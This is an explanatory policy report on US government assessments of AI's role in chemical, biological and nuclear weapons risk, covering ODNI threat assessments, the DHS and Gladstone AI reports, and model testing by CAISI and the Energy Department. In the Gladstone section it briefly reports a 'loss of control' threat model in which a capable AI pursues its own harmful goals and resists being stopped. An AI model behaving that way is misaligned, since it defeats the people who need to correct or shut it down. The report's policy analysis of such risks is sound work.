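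It's also unclear how much the AI contributed. A review of the preprint on PREreview, a site for comments on unpublished papers, praised the laboratory work but criticized the lack of explicit baselines. Without comparisons to other ways of producing candidate genomes, nobody can calculate the ΔAI that the Academies wanted to measure.

The experiment is little evidence that AI has made dangerous viruses easy to create. In *AI can now be used to design brand-new viruses*, King told Live Science that the method takes a lot of expertise and time, and that anyone who wanted a deadly virus would probably find older methods easier. He has an interest in saying so, but the results support him. About 94% of the assembled genomes failed, even though a skilled team was working with a small, familiar virus.

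The Academies' main conclusion, that AI tools could not be used to design and build an agent capable of causing an epidemic, therefore still holds on this evidence. Their emphasis on data has also held up. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI‑Designed Viruses Are a Test of Whether Biosecurity Can Keep Pace* reports that Evo 2 performed poorly on proteins from viruses that infect humans, as its developers intended when they removed those viruses from the training data. But this protection lasts only until someone trains the model on the excluded data.

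AI-assisted design of whole genomes is still a small field. CAS, a division of the American Chemical Society that indexes scientific literature, counted 88 publications on AI-assisted genetic design, of which eight dealt with whole genomes or chromosomes. Building and testing designs may become easier sooner. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) describes automated laboratories in which AI runs experiments with little or no human participation. The 2025 panel had said such laboratories could make building and testing easier.

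### The government's response to the phage result

The phage paper exposed a weakness in the if-then strategy. The panel's trigger was a model that could "predictably" generate a new virus able to replicate. An official could call 16 successes out of 285 predictable, because a team that builds a few hundred candidates can expect some to work. Another could reasonably say that a method that fails 94% of the time doesn't produce viruses predictably. The panel left the agencies to set the thresholds, so readers can't tell from the public study whether the result met the trigger.

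Public evidence that the agencies have put the strategy into practice is hard to find. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, urged CAISI to start evaluating advanced design tools, which suggests that regular testing wasn't yet in place.

Federal policy has focused on the step where a design is turned into physical material. The Congressional Research Service explains that the White House's July 2026 policy on high-risk biological research doesn't prohibit purely computational work, including developing design models, unless it involves an entity such as a country of concern. It does cover plans to make a dangerous agent designed on a computer. In November 2026 the White House also set rules for screening DNA orders, which place duties on suppliers and their customers but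 not necessarily on the developers of design tools.

This approach fits the Academies' finding that production remains difficult. It also fits a commentary published with the *Science* paper on the phage result, in which Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University called for legally required screening of DNA orders, according to Xinhua. The disadvantage is that officials may learn of a new capability only when a laboratory announces it, which the if-then strategy was supposed to prevent.

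### Expert scoring as a method

The main advantage of the Academies' method is that outsiders can challenge its conclusions more easily than those of the public strategies. Someone who disagrees about in situ synthesis can see which of the four ratings to dispute. When the phage preprint appeared, readers could check it against the 2018 entry on new pathogens and the bottleneck that had kept that entry's rating low.

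Four of the 2018 panel's seven meetings were closed, and the members issued a consensus, so the ranking doesn't show how much they disagreed. An official would want to know if, for example, seven members thought a danger was high and six thought it was low.

The results also depend on who sits on the panel. The National Academies list the 2018 members' experience as synthetic biology, biosafety, microbiology, public health, bioinformatics and risk assessment. This experience qualified them well to judge what a laboratory can do, but less well to judge what a terrorist group would try. Three members served on both panels: Boyle, Gigi Kwik Gronvall of Johns Hopkins and Michael Imperiale of the University of Michigan, who chaired the first and co-chaired the second. The overlap made the studies more consistent, but it also meant that the second was not a fully independent check on the first.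 Boyle's employer had a commercial interest in the field, and the National Academies flagged a conflict-of-interest disclosure beside his name in 2018. A ban on such ties would have excluded some of the people who knew most about current practice.

The ratings contain no probabilities, which is a bigger problem for anyone setting a budget. "High concern" could mean a one-in-ten chance of an attack over the next decade or a one-in-a-thousand chance, which would justify very different spending. A relative ranking also can't show whether the total danger is growing, because some threat ranks first whether the total rises or falls. Such a ranking is hard to prove wrong, too. If the 2025 panel had estimated the chance that an AI-designed viral genome would replicate within two years, readers could now judge how accurate the estimate was.

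Any percentage would have rested on opinion, as the university survey's scores out of seven did, because there have been so few biological attacks to learn from. But a range from each member, published without names, would have shown how much the members disagreed and how uncertain they were.

Expert scores also go out of date quickly. The 2018 panel called its ranking a snapshot in time. The Academies published the AI study seven years later, and the phage preprint appeared less than a year after that study's last public meeting. Frequent updates need a permanent group of experts, and the Academies are reorganizing. An Academies agenda shows that in October 2025 the Board on Life Sciences, one of the boards behind the AI study, was preparing to become a "program area" and choosing about two priorities for the next three to five years.

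## The intelligence community's annual threat assessments, 2024 to 2026

The National Academies assumed an attacker's intent and asked what biology would allow that person to do. Intelligence analysts also study intent and can use secret information. Their main public account is the Annual Threat Assessment, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) gives Congress each year. The 2024 assessment warned that AI could lead to new chemical weapons. The 2025 and 2026 assessments omitted this warning.

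### How ODNI produces the assessment

Congress requires the annual threat assessment under section 617 of the Intelligence Authorization Act for fiscal year 2021. The National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts within ODNI, prepares it with the CIA, the FBI and the other intelligence agencies. ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2025) describes the assessment as an "official, coordinated evaluation", so it's closer to an agreed position than to one analyst's opinion. The Council also offers policymakers more information in a classified setting.

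The annual threat assessment deals mainly with the most direct and serious threats of the next year. It can be out of date when it appears. ODNI released its *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2024) on March 11, using information up to January 22.

In 2024 ODNI said that the order of topics didn't necessarily show their importance, but it dropped that sentence the following year. ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) begins with threats to the homeland and then covers technology, types of weapon and regions of the world. When Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard presented the report to the Senate Intelligence Committee, she said this order follows the priorities in the President's National Security Strategy (*DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, 2026).

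Words such as "probably" have set meanings in intelligence writing. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, ties them to ranges of probability:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely, probably | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

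For example, ODNI wrote in 2026 that China "probably" has chemical and biological warfare capabilities that threaten US forces. Taken literally, "probably" means a 55 to 80% chance, which leaves at least a 20% chance that China doesn't have them.

Confidence describes how good the evidence and reasoning behind a judgement are, not how likely the event is. An analyst might think an attack very unlikely but have low confidence in that judgement because the sources are poor. The directive tells analysts not to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, so that readers don't confuse them.

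In practice, analysts use the scale loosely. In 2025 ODNI wrote that China "most likely" had capabilities relevant to chemical and biological warfare. The directive doesn't list that phrase, so readers can't tell whether the estimate has changed. A contributor to the national security publication The Cipher Brief, who has written and edited thousands of assessments, says only a tiny percentage used the directive's framework.

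The scale is even less helpful for AI, because ODNI mostly describes new technology with "could", "may" and "has the potential to", which have no assigned probability range. A statement that AI could produce a new chemical weapon is true whether the chance is 1% or 50%.

### AI and WMD in the three editions

| Subject | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and weapons | AI might lead to new chemical weapons | China is pursuing "intelligent weapons"; Russia uses AI against drones | AI may help with "weapons and systems design" |
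| Biotechnology and weapons | Advances in four fields could enable new biological threats | No general warning | The same four fields, with accidents added |
| Terrorists and CBRN weapons | Terrorists remain interested, and instructions circulate online | No mention | No mention |

ODNI's 2024 warning is only part of a sentence in a passage on disruptive technology. ODNI lists possible unintended consequences of AI, from deepfakes and misinformation to AI-generated computer viruses "or new chemical weapons". It doesn't say who might make such a weapon, how AI would help or how likely this is.

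A few lines later, ODNI comes close to explaining how AI could help, but in a passage about medicine. It says that machine-learning models can predict how a potential drug might behave in the body, which reduces laboratory work. Similar predictions could in principle help someone search for a poison, though ODNI doesn't make that connection.

In the 2024 passage on terrorism, ODNI also says that terrorists will stay interested in chemical, biological and radioactive materials, and that they share instructions "of varied credibility" on social media and in online forums. A chatbot could help a novice work out which instructions are credible. But ODNI doesn't mention AI in this passage or in the WMD section, so even in 2024 readers had to make that connection themselves.

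In 2025 ODNI arranged the report by actor, starting with criminals and terrorists, followed by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It discussed AI under China and Russia, saying for instance that the Chinese military probably planned to use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to create fake news and imitate people online. It assessed WMD separately for each country and did not link them to AI. ODNI also dropped the general warning about biotechnology and the passage on terrorists' interest in CBRN materials.

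The 2026 assessment gave AI its own section. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) judges that ODNI treated the subject far more prominently than in the two previous years. The statement most relevant to proliferation is that AI "has the potential to aid in weapons and systems design". ODNI probably meant conventional weapons, because the phrase appears in a passage on the defense industry, next to targeting, cyber operations and uncrewed vehicles, but the wording is broad enough to include a nerve agent or a nuclear warhead.

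The WMD section brings back the biotechnology warning. ODNI says that advances in bioinformatics, synthetic biology, nanotechnology and genomic editing could lead to novel biological threats, or to accidents that release a pathogen. The warning doesn't mention AI. Bioinformatics, the use of computers to analyze biological data, arguably covers biological design tools. But the list is poor evidence that analysts had the latest AI models in mind, because ODNI named the same four fields in the same order in 2024.

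In the terrorism section, ODNI considers a lone attacker based in the United States the most likely source of a terrorist attack at home, and describes how extremists recruit teenagers through social media. The section mentions neither AI nor CBRN weapons. This omission is notable because chatbots could help untrained lone attackers more than other attackers.

Gabbard also discussed AI and weapons of mass destruction separately in her testimony. She told senators on March 18, 2026 that AI could aid weapons design, which she linked to threats "on the battlefield". Later she said, without mentioning AI, that the threat from nuclear proliferation and from chemical and biological warfare was growing. Her one specific example of AI misuse was a data extortion operation in August 2025. She used almost the same words before the House committee the next day, according to *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement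 as Delivered to HPSCI* (Gabbard, 2026). The senators asked about Ukraine, the war in Iran, cyberthreats and elections, among other subjects, according to *Senate Intelligence Committee Holds 2026 Worldwide Threats Hearing* (Wang, 2026).

### State weapons programs come first

In its 2026 assessment, ODNI gives most of the space on WMD threats to governments that already have such weapons, though it doesn't rank the threats by number. It expects the number of missiles that can reach the United States to grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. China and Russia are developing nuclear-capable systems to get past US missile defenses, and North Korea is expanding its arsenal. Russia is also working on a satellite that would carry a nuclear weapon to destroy other satellites.

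ODNI says Russia's military has used chemicals in thousands of attacks on Ukrainian forces since 2022. A year earlier, it had referred to hundreds of reported attacks. Russian intelligence services have also used the nerve agent Novichok in two assassination attempts since 2018. Even so, ODNI thinks Moscow will probably avoid large-scale use of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons unless the conflict with Ukraine changes significantly.

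ODNI says that China, North Korea and Russia probably still have the knowledge and capability to make and use traditional pathogens and toxins as weapons. It adds that most states with chemical or biological programs developed them for limited purposes such as targeted killings, though some have recently pursued or expanded larger battlefield capabilities.

ODNI discusses fentanyl under illicit drugs, not in the WMD section, although President Trump had designated it a WMD three months earlier. ODNI attributes more than 38,000 deaths in a year to fentanyl and other synthetic opioids.

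It makes sense for a one-year assessment to concentrate on existing arsenals and ongoing attacks, because analysts can count missile tests and examine the victims of a chemical attack, while the evidence on AI mostly concerns what somebody might do. But this approach will tend to underrate a danger that is unlikely in any one year and would kill a great many people.

ODNI also acknowledges that dual-use technologies make it harder for the agencies to notice new capabilities, follow their progress and find ways to counter them, "including for WMD efforts". The comment follows a sentence about delivery systems, so it's unclear exactly which technologies ODNI means, but it fits AI. A laboratory that uses an AI design tool to look for a toxin may need only ordinary computers at that stage. If analysts have trouble seeing such work, a lack of reports about it is weak evidence that nobody is doing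 it.

### Why the warning may have disappeared

The one-year horizon may explain the omission, if analysts thought nobody was likely to make a weapon with AI's help before the next edition. But ODNI doesn't apply the limit strictly. It projects missile numbers for 2035 and discusses the danger from a quantum computer able to break current encryption, which no country has built. The 2024 edition included the warning despite having the same horizon.

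The agencies may say more in secret. The Senate committee planned a closed session for half an hour after the public one, and evidence that a particular group was using AI would be highly sensitive. But a warning as general as the 2024 one reveals no sources, so secrecy doesn't easily explain why ODNI removed it.

Political priorities could also have played a part. The warning was missing from the first edition after Trump returned to office, and it wasn't the only subject dropped. In Rev's transcript, *Senate Intelligence Hearing on 3/18/26* (2026), Senator Mark Warner, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that for the first time since 2017, ODNI had written nothing about foreign attempts to influence US elections. He said the agencies were no longer "being allowed to speak honestly" about that threat. He made no such accusation about AI and weapons in his opening statement.

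The National Security Strategy can't be the original cause, because the White House published it more than eight months after the 2025 assessment. ODNI also kept a detailed WMD section in 2026, even though proliferation isn't among the strategy's five priorities. In *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right*, Montgomery and Yang (2026) of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, call the assessment "sharper" than the strategy's intelligence analysis. They complain that ODNI hedges on cyber operations and Taiwan.

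The agencies have to coordinate the text, so they may also have deleted the clause to settle a disagreement over it. But ODNI does sometimes publish disagreements. In 2024 it set out which agencies thought COVID-19 had probably come from an infected animal, which suspected a laboratory and which couldn't decide. It has reported no such split over AI and weapons.

Layout may also partly explain the change. The 2025 report was arranged by actor, which left no obvious place for a technology that anyone might misuse. In 2026, however, ODNI restored a technology section and the biotechnology warning, but not the reference to AI and chemical weapons.

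Under the directive on analytic standards, analysts are supposed to explain how their major judgements differ from earlier ones. ODNI didn't explain this omission, perhaps because a few words in a list didn't count as a major judgement. The omission alone doesn't show that the agencies think the risk has fallen or that anyone suppressed a warning.

### A bill to require a separate assessment

Congress may not have to rely on what ODNI chooses to include in its annual threat assessments. August Pfluger, a Texas Republican who chairs the House subcommittee on counterterrorism and intelligence, sponsored a bill that would require a yearly public assessment of how terrorists use generative AI (models that produce text, images and other content). The House Homeland Security Committee's report on the bill, *Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act* (2025), contains the bill's full text.

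The Department of Homeland Security would write the assessment in consultation with the Director of National Intelligence. The first would be due within a year of the bill becoming law, with another every year for five years after that. Each would have to analyze incidents from the previous calendar year in which a foreign terrorist organization or individual used generative AI, or tried to, for either of two purposes:

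- spreading extremist messages, radicalizing people and recruiting them;
- improving their ability to develop or deploy CBRN weapons.

The department would also have to recommend countermeasures, publish the unclassified part on its website and brief Congress within 30 days. It could put sensitive material in a classified annex. The bill would require the department to exchange information with fusion centers, the state and local offices that pool intelligence from different levels of government. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the bill would cost less than $500,000 from 2026 to 2030.

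This would force the government to address AI and CBRN weapons together, in public, every year. Even a report of no known incidents would be more informative than the current Annual Threat Assessment. But incidents are a poor measure of a risk that has produced few cases. The department could truthfully report none for several years while the models became much more capable, and the bill doesn't require it to test models or forecast their future capabilities. The bill also doesn't cover state weapons programs. It's unclear whether "foreign" applies to individuals as well as organizations, which matters because ODNI thinks the most likely attacker is already in the United States.

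The committee seems to have been thinking mainly about propaganda. In explaining why the law is needed, it describes fake videos and false information on social media but doesn't mention CBRN weapons. The hearing behind the bill was about online recruitment and radicalization. A department that followed the committee's emphasis could write mostly about propaganda and very little about weapons.

The committee approved the bill 21 to 0 in September 2025, and the House passed it that November. *Subcommittee Chairman Pfluger Requests GAO Review of Threats Posed by AI-Enabled Terrorism* (2026), a House Homeland Security Committee news release from March, mentions no later step. The bill also needs the Senate's approval and the President's signature. If it isn't law when the current Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

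In a letter of March 17, 2026, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), Pfluger also asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, to review how AI has changed extremists' ability to carry out terrorist activities, how it has changed the work of law enforcement and intelligence agencies, and how those agencies work with technology companies to stop misuse. This request is separate from GAO's own covert test of chatbots. Pfluger doesn't mention CBRN weapons in the letter, although his first question is broad enough to include them.

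## Two government reports of 2024 on AI and weapons of mass destruction

ODNI's 2024 warning about AI and chemical weapons took up part of one sentence, but two much longer documents on AI and WMD came out the same year. The CWMD Office, in the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), wrote one for President Biden and treated AI as an aid to people making known types of weapon. Gladstone AI, a small company, wrote the other under a State Department contract and argued that advanced AI was itself becoming a new class of weapon.

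### The order behind the Homeland Security report

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, gave the Secretary of Homeland Security 180 days to evaluate how people might misuse AI to develop or produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) threats (Federal Register, 2023). The Secretary had to consult the Energy Department, the White House science office, and experts from AI companies, universities and outside groups that evaluate models. The Secretary's report had to identify the types of model that might pose a risk and recommend ways of "regulating or overseeing" them. The same part of the order required the Pentagon to commission the National Academies' study of AI and biology.

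DHS released excerpts on April 29, 2024. The full 24 pages came out on June 21, according to the trade publication MeriTalk.

The office relied on consultation. Mary Ellen Callahan, the assistant secretary who ran it, described the process on a podcast from the Washington AI Network (2024). Her staff talked to every major developer of large language models and to allied governments, trade associations, think tanks and academics. They then circulated the findings among federal agencies several times. She didn't mention any experiments on the models.

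Callahan had a reason to want the report to look important, because the office had faced termination while her staff were writing it. She said the result demonstrated the office's value. But she also said the work had left her less worried about AI than before, which an official exaggerating the threat to save her office would be unlikely to say.

### What Homeland Security found

The order covered all four kinds of CBRN weapon, but the office concentrated on chemical and biological ones. In *How the Department of Homeland Security's WMD office sees the AI threat*, Callahan told Nover that this was because AI was further along in chemistry and biology, and some models had already been trained on information about both. The Energy Department was also writing a separate, classified report on nuclear and radiological threats. This division of labor was sensible, but it meant the public saw much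 less of the government's thinking on AI and nuclear weapons than on chemical and biological ones.

DHS concluded that AI tools may over time affect "the means, accessibility, or likelihood of a successful CBRN attack", as quoted in Nextgov's *DHS report details AI’s potential to amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024). That wording is broad enough to cover almost any outcome. Callahan was more specific on the podcast, saying that AI had not yet made it easier to create a chemical or biological threat and that she wanted standards in place before it did.

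Some news coverage gave a stronger impression. *Emerging AI technologies make it easier for bad actors* (Barr, 2024) was an ABC News story on the excerpts, and its headline described the danger in the present tense. In the story, Javed Ali, a former counterterrorism official, told Barr that AI would probably help more with research and theoretical design than with manufacture. According to Axios' *DHS* (2024), DHS found that some chemical and biological models had high failure rates, invented facts or relied on doubtful data, but expected further development to make them more accurate.

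The report's most useful finding is DHS's warning that an attacker could use a cloud laboratory to develop parts of a weapon remotely and perhaps anonymously. These laboratories run experiments for customers who send instructions over the internet. Most of the reassuring assessments of AI rely on laboratory work being difficult, and a cloud laboratory could make some of it easier by supplying equipment and doing skilled work for the customer. It isn't clear how much skill the customer would still need. Laboratories' checks on customers and their requests would also be a good way to catch an attacker.

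DHS also found that the country had no "overarching legal or regulatory framework" for overseeing AI research and development, according to FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges*. Several agencies shared the work. Callahan saw some benefit in this, because officials could draw on laws about exports, technology transfer, intellectual property and crime. But she told Nover she would like the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards reinstated. The lapse of these security rules for sites that hold dangerous chemicals weakened a physical barrier that AI advice can't remove.

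### Guidance before regulation

The order had invited recommendations on regulation, but Callahan said DHS was not initially asking for new powers. She wanted to build on the voluntary safety commitments that AI companies had made to the White House in 2023.

Callahan drew on an example from her earlier career. In the early 2000s, internet advertisers promised to regulate themselves, but each company applied the promises differently, which led to a race to the bottom. She concluded that AI companies needed common, detailed standards. Her example also supports the stronger conclusion that such standards need enforcement, since she acknowledged that the advertising scheme had no real enforcement mechanism. She did suggest that a company that broke its voluntary commitments might face civil penalties.

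DHS preferred to give developers benchmarks for their own tests, mainly through the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI), rather than have the government red-team private models. A precise list of what a chatbot must never reveal would also be useful to an attacker, so Callahan wanted experts to turn sensitive knowledge into unclassified guidance that couldn't be used as instructions. For model evaluators who needed to know more, DHS proposed training on specific materials and methods, with background checks or security clearances required.

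DHS also recommended criteria for keeping sensitive information, such as genetic sequences linked to disease or toxicity, out of public databases that AI developers could use to train models. The proposal fits the National Academies' later warning about such data but conflicts with their call for large public datasets, unless officials can agree on a small set of data to restrict. It could also do little about information already used to train models.

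DHS also proposed a "safe harbor" for people who report problems. Callahan gave the example of someone who accidentally creates a new threat, or notices one being developed, and might be afraid to tell the government. Protection from prosecution would encourage such reports, but she said this might require regulation, which the office was not yet seeking.

### How Gladstone gathered its evidence

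The State Department's interest in AI began before ChatGPT was released. Brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who ran Gladstone, had been briefing officials since 2021, according to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*. Many officials agreed that the risks were significant but said another team was responsible for them. The brothers eventually found the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, which already dealt with WMD risks from emerging technologies. In October 2022 the bureau invited bids for a report to help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitored. Gladstone, which had four people, won the $250,000 contract.

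Gladstone had helped interest its client in the subject before bidding for the work. It also sold AI briefings to government, and its plan recommended that the government spend heavily on educating officials about AI. These are reasons to look closely at the evidence for its findings, though they don't make the findings wrong.

The two reports weren't entirely independent. In a Gladstone AI press release, former DHS adviser Steve Bunnell credited the company with bringing the department's leaders "up to speed on advanced AI".

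Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) say they worked for thirteen months on *Defense in Depth*, the action plan they delivered that February, and drew on conversations with more than 200 people. These included government officials from the United States, Britain and Canada, security experts and staff at the leading AI companies. Jeremie Harris said in GZERO's *Avoiding extinction* that the team also sought out skeptics and held workshops where WMD experts from several agencies challenged its analysis and recommendations.

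Gladstone made a serious effort to find informed opinion but presented the results poorly. In *On the Gladstone Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz already agreed with most of what the report described, but thought it would fail to persuade an informed skeptic. He pointed out that the report supported its claim about weak precautions at AI companies with three people's accounts, out of about 200 interviews. He wanted to know what share of those interviewed thought their own company was unprepared.

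An official can't derive the probability of a chemical or biological attack from the one set of numbers in the interviews. Gladstone asked experts at leading companies for the chance that an AI incident would cause "global and irreversible effects" in 2024. Their answers ranged from 4% to 20%, according to Egan's CNN story *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene*. Gladstone acknowledged that the estimates were informal and probably biased. Mowshowitz noted that the question was also vague, because an election that AI helped to decide might count.

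### Why Gladstone called AI "WMD-like"

Harris and colleagues describe two kinds of risk. AI could be "WMD-enabling", meaning it helps someone obtain a weapon, which is close to DHS's view. It could also be "WMD-like", with effects on the scale of a WMD even if no CBRN weapon is involved. Examples of WMD-like risks include cyberattacks that cripple critical infrastructure and swarms of armed robots.

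They also compare how AI and weapons spread. In *Survey of AI Technologies and AI R&D Trajectories*, an earlier document for the State Department, Harris, Harris and Beall (2023) argue that anyone who buys, copies or steals a powerful model could adapt it as a weapon for hundreds of dollars. Because of this low cost, they call advanced AI "a fundamentally new type of WMD-like technology".

The cost argument is a good reason to worry about proliferation, but it weakens the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons, because each additional bomb needs more uranium or plutonium.

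The larger departure from counter-WMD policy is what Gladstone calls loss of control, in which a very capable AI system might pursue harmful goals of its own and resist attempts to stop it. The usual calculation for a WMD threat starts with the chance that someone attempts an attack, so it does not cover a case where nobody intends one. This is a different problem from a terrorist using a chatbot, and evidence for one has little bearing on the other.

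The two reports disagreed about the facts where they discussed the same danger. Harris and colleagues wrote in November 2023 that AI could already support "the re-engineering of biochemical compounds by untrained users". Callahan said eight months later that AI had not yet made a chemical or biological threat easier to create. Both statements could be true if untrained users could redesign a compound on a computer but not produce it. This would support DHS, because those users still couldn't make a weapon.

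Gladstone's 2023 survey also predicted that within three years AI systems would "very likely" demonstrate at least some of several dangerous capabilities, such as carrying out catastrophic malware attacks, helping to design biological weapons and directing swarms of autonomous agents. That period ended in November 2026. AI agents that carry out long tasks are now in wide use, so part of the forecast looks sound. But the forecast could come true without any change in the risk from CBRN weapons, since only one of the three examples concerned them.

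### Controlling models or controlling weapons

Gladstone's proposals follow from its view that the model itself is dangerous. Harris and colleagues called for interim safeguards and tighter controls on the supply of advanced chips within one to three years. During that time, the government would also prepare for AI emergencies and fund safety research. Congress would then establish civil and criminal liability for harm and create an agency to license advanced AI. The last step would be an international system with its own agency to verify compliance.

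Their measure of safety resembles "breakout time" in nuclear policy, which is how long a country would need to produce enough material for a bomb. For AI, it is how long someone starting from scratch would need to match the best existing system. They illustrated the idea with rules that would keep anyone from training an equivalent of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, in less than 18 months.

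The agency would use computing power to decide which models needed permission and which nobody could train. Mowshowitz reports that in Gladstone's illustration, the top tier, for models too risky to develop, started at 10^25 calculations. An outside estimate put GPT-4's training at about twice that, so that threshold would have banned a model already on sale. Mowshowitz thought an outright ban should start no lower than 10^27. In a reply to his post, one of the report's authors said the numbers were examples, not recommendations. Mowshowitz answered that people would treat them as proposals anyway.

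Gladstone acknowledged, in a passage quoted by TIME, that limits on chips could stop working as better programming methods let developers get the same capability from less computing power. The company suggested that the agency might explore blocking publication of research that makes AI more efficient, but conceded that this could prove unworkable.

Gladstone also wanted the government to urgently consider whether to outlaw publishing the weights, or trained parameters, of powerful models, possibly with prison sentences. Edouard Harris argued that releasing a model is irreversible and that users can cheaply remove its safeguards. This was the strongest part of Gladstone's case, and DHS addressed the subject less fully. Callahan told Nover that open-source models weren't the focus of her report and that she cared more about the data inside a model, though restricting data can't recall a model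 that is already public.

Some models would fall mainly under one of the two approaches. Gladstone would require a license for a very large model that is excellent at cyberattacks and poor at chemistry, but the CWMD Office would have little reason to get involved. A small biological design tool trained on data about dangerous viruses might use too little computing power to need Gladstone's license, but DHS aimed its recommendations on data and design tools at exactly this kind of tool.

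DHS's approach is more useful to an agency that must stop chemical and biological attacks, because it directs attention to laboratories, suppliers and sensitive data, where an attacker has to do something officials can detect. Bajema and Zarka later called AI's effect on proliferation evolutionary, which is closer to DHS's view than to Gladstone's. Gladstone's approach would make more sense for a government worried about AI as a whole, but such a government would gain little from the phrase "WMD-like", which has no legal effect, unlike the fentanyl order.

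Critics mostly doubted the proposed remedies. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told TIME that the government was "extremely unlikely" to ban training above a threshold. He also asked whether a ban on open models would just send developers to Europe. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, saw both "a lot of hype" and real threats, according to TheStreet's *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (2024).

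A State Department official confirmed to Egan that the department had commissioned the report but said it didn't represent the government's views. The department didn't answer TIME's question about whether the nonproliferation bureau had decided to add AI to its list. That decision was the original purpose of the contract, so it would be the best evidence of whether the report had any effect.

### The DHS recommendations after January 2025

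President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, according to a note in the U.S. Code. DHS had published its report seven months earlier. The report's recommendations had never been binding, so the revocation cancelled no rules, but it removed the presidential instruction behind them. Callahan had said in July 2024 that her staff were working on an implementation plan, and DHS told Nextgov that it would work through coordination groups led by the White House. The government later cut counter-WMD offices, including the CWMD Office.

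Four of the recommendations have some visible connection to later policy:

| DHS recommendation | Later policy |
|---|---|
| A standard framework for testing models before release | Partly adopted: CAISI tests models for the Commerce Department |
| Customer checks for high-risk tools and services | Partly adopted: the November 2026 rules on DNA orders place duties on suppliers and customers |
| Federal guidance on releasing the code and weights of biological and chemical models | Not adopted in the July 2026 policy on high-risk research, which mostly leaves the development of design tools alone |
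| Sharing information on AI and CBRN threats with state and local authorities | Proposed in part: the terrorism bill that the House passed in November 2025 would require exchanges with fusion centers |

None of these connections shows that DHS's advice caused the later policy. The AI Safety Institute already existed when DHS published its report, and the executive order had dealt with DNA orders in a separate provision.

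The fate of the other recommendations is unknown:

- criteria for keeping sensitive chemical and biological data out of public databases;
- more oversight of cloud laboratories, and an official in each biological laboratory to watch the step from digital design to physical material;
- standard test questions for chatbots, with thresholds for unacceptably dangerous answers;
- CBRN training for vetted evaluators;
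- reports of hazards that people discover after a model's release;
- a safe harbor for people who report threats;
- protection of model weights against theft and leaks;
- the addition of AI risks to the national biodefense plan and three existing national security memorandums;
- common rules for classifying information about AI and CBRN weapons;
- public education about AI's capabilities and risks.

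The revocation alone doesn't show that agencies dropped these, since they may have carried out some of them under another name or in secret. The administration has not rejected government testing in general. A later executive order set up classified assessments of what AI models can do in cyber operations, according to FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*.

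## How the Commerce and Energy departments test AI models for weapons knowledge

The 2024 Homeland Security report relied on consultation, whereas staff at the Commerce and Energy departments test the models themselves. Commerce looks for chemical and biological knowledge, among other risks, and Energy looks for nuclear knowledge. A test lets officials measure what a model can do rather than guess, but it covers only one model at one moment and doesn't show whether anybody intends an attack.

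### Who tests for what

President Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (October 2024) divided the work by type of weapon and by how secret the knowledge is. Commerce's AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, would lead voluntary, unclassified tests of models before release, covering biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI systems that act on their own. The Energy Department would lead on nuclear and radiological risks through the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear warheads. The National Security Agency (NSA) would run classified tests of hacking ability.

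No single agency led classified chemical and biological testing. Biden told Energy, Homeland Security and the institute to write a roadmap for it, and told Energy to set up a pilot project with secure facilities. The roadmap had to consider how to keep others from mistaking the tests for work on offensive weapons. An international treaty bans the development of biological weapons, and a government scientist who asks a model how to make a pathogen more harmful, then checks whether the answer would work, is doing some of the same work as a weapon designer.

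The institute was also supposed to coordinate the agencies' testing. Other agencies had to send it their results within 30 days, and it would tell developers about any serious danger. Biden wanted the institute to test at least two unreleased advanced models within 180 days. But every deadline he set for testing fell after he left office. The earliest, for NNSA and the NSA to develop their testing capability, was in February 2025.

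President Trump replaced the memorandum on June 5, 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinds Biden's version "and associated guidance". Most of the new text is about getting AI to soldiers and intelligence analysts more quickly. It calls for standard methods of testing the systems that the agencies themselves use. Biden's version had separated the question of whether a model is reliable enough for an analyst from whether it would help someone poison people. The new memorandum's public text assigns nobody to test models for CBRN knowledge, though a classified annex due in early September may assign someone.

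Three days earlier Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which set up the government's classified cyber assessments. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to qualify, in consultation with Commerce and other offices. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, an Arms Control Association article, Klare (2026) reads the two June directives as a turn toward a more cautious policy. That reading is fair for hacking, but the public texts don't extend the same caution to chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

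Biden's division of labor has therefore survived better in practice than on paper:

| Subject of the test | Lead under the 2024 memorandum | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
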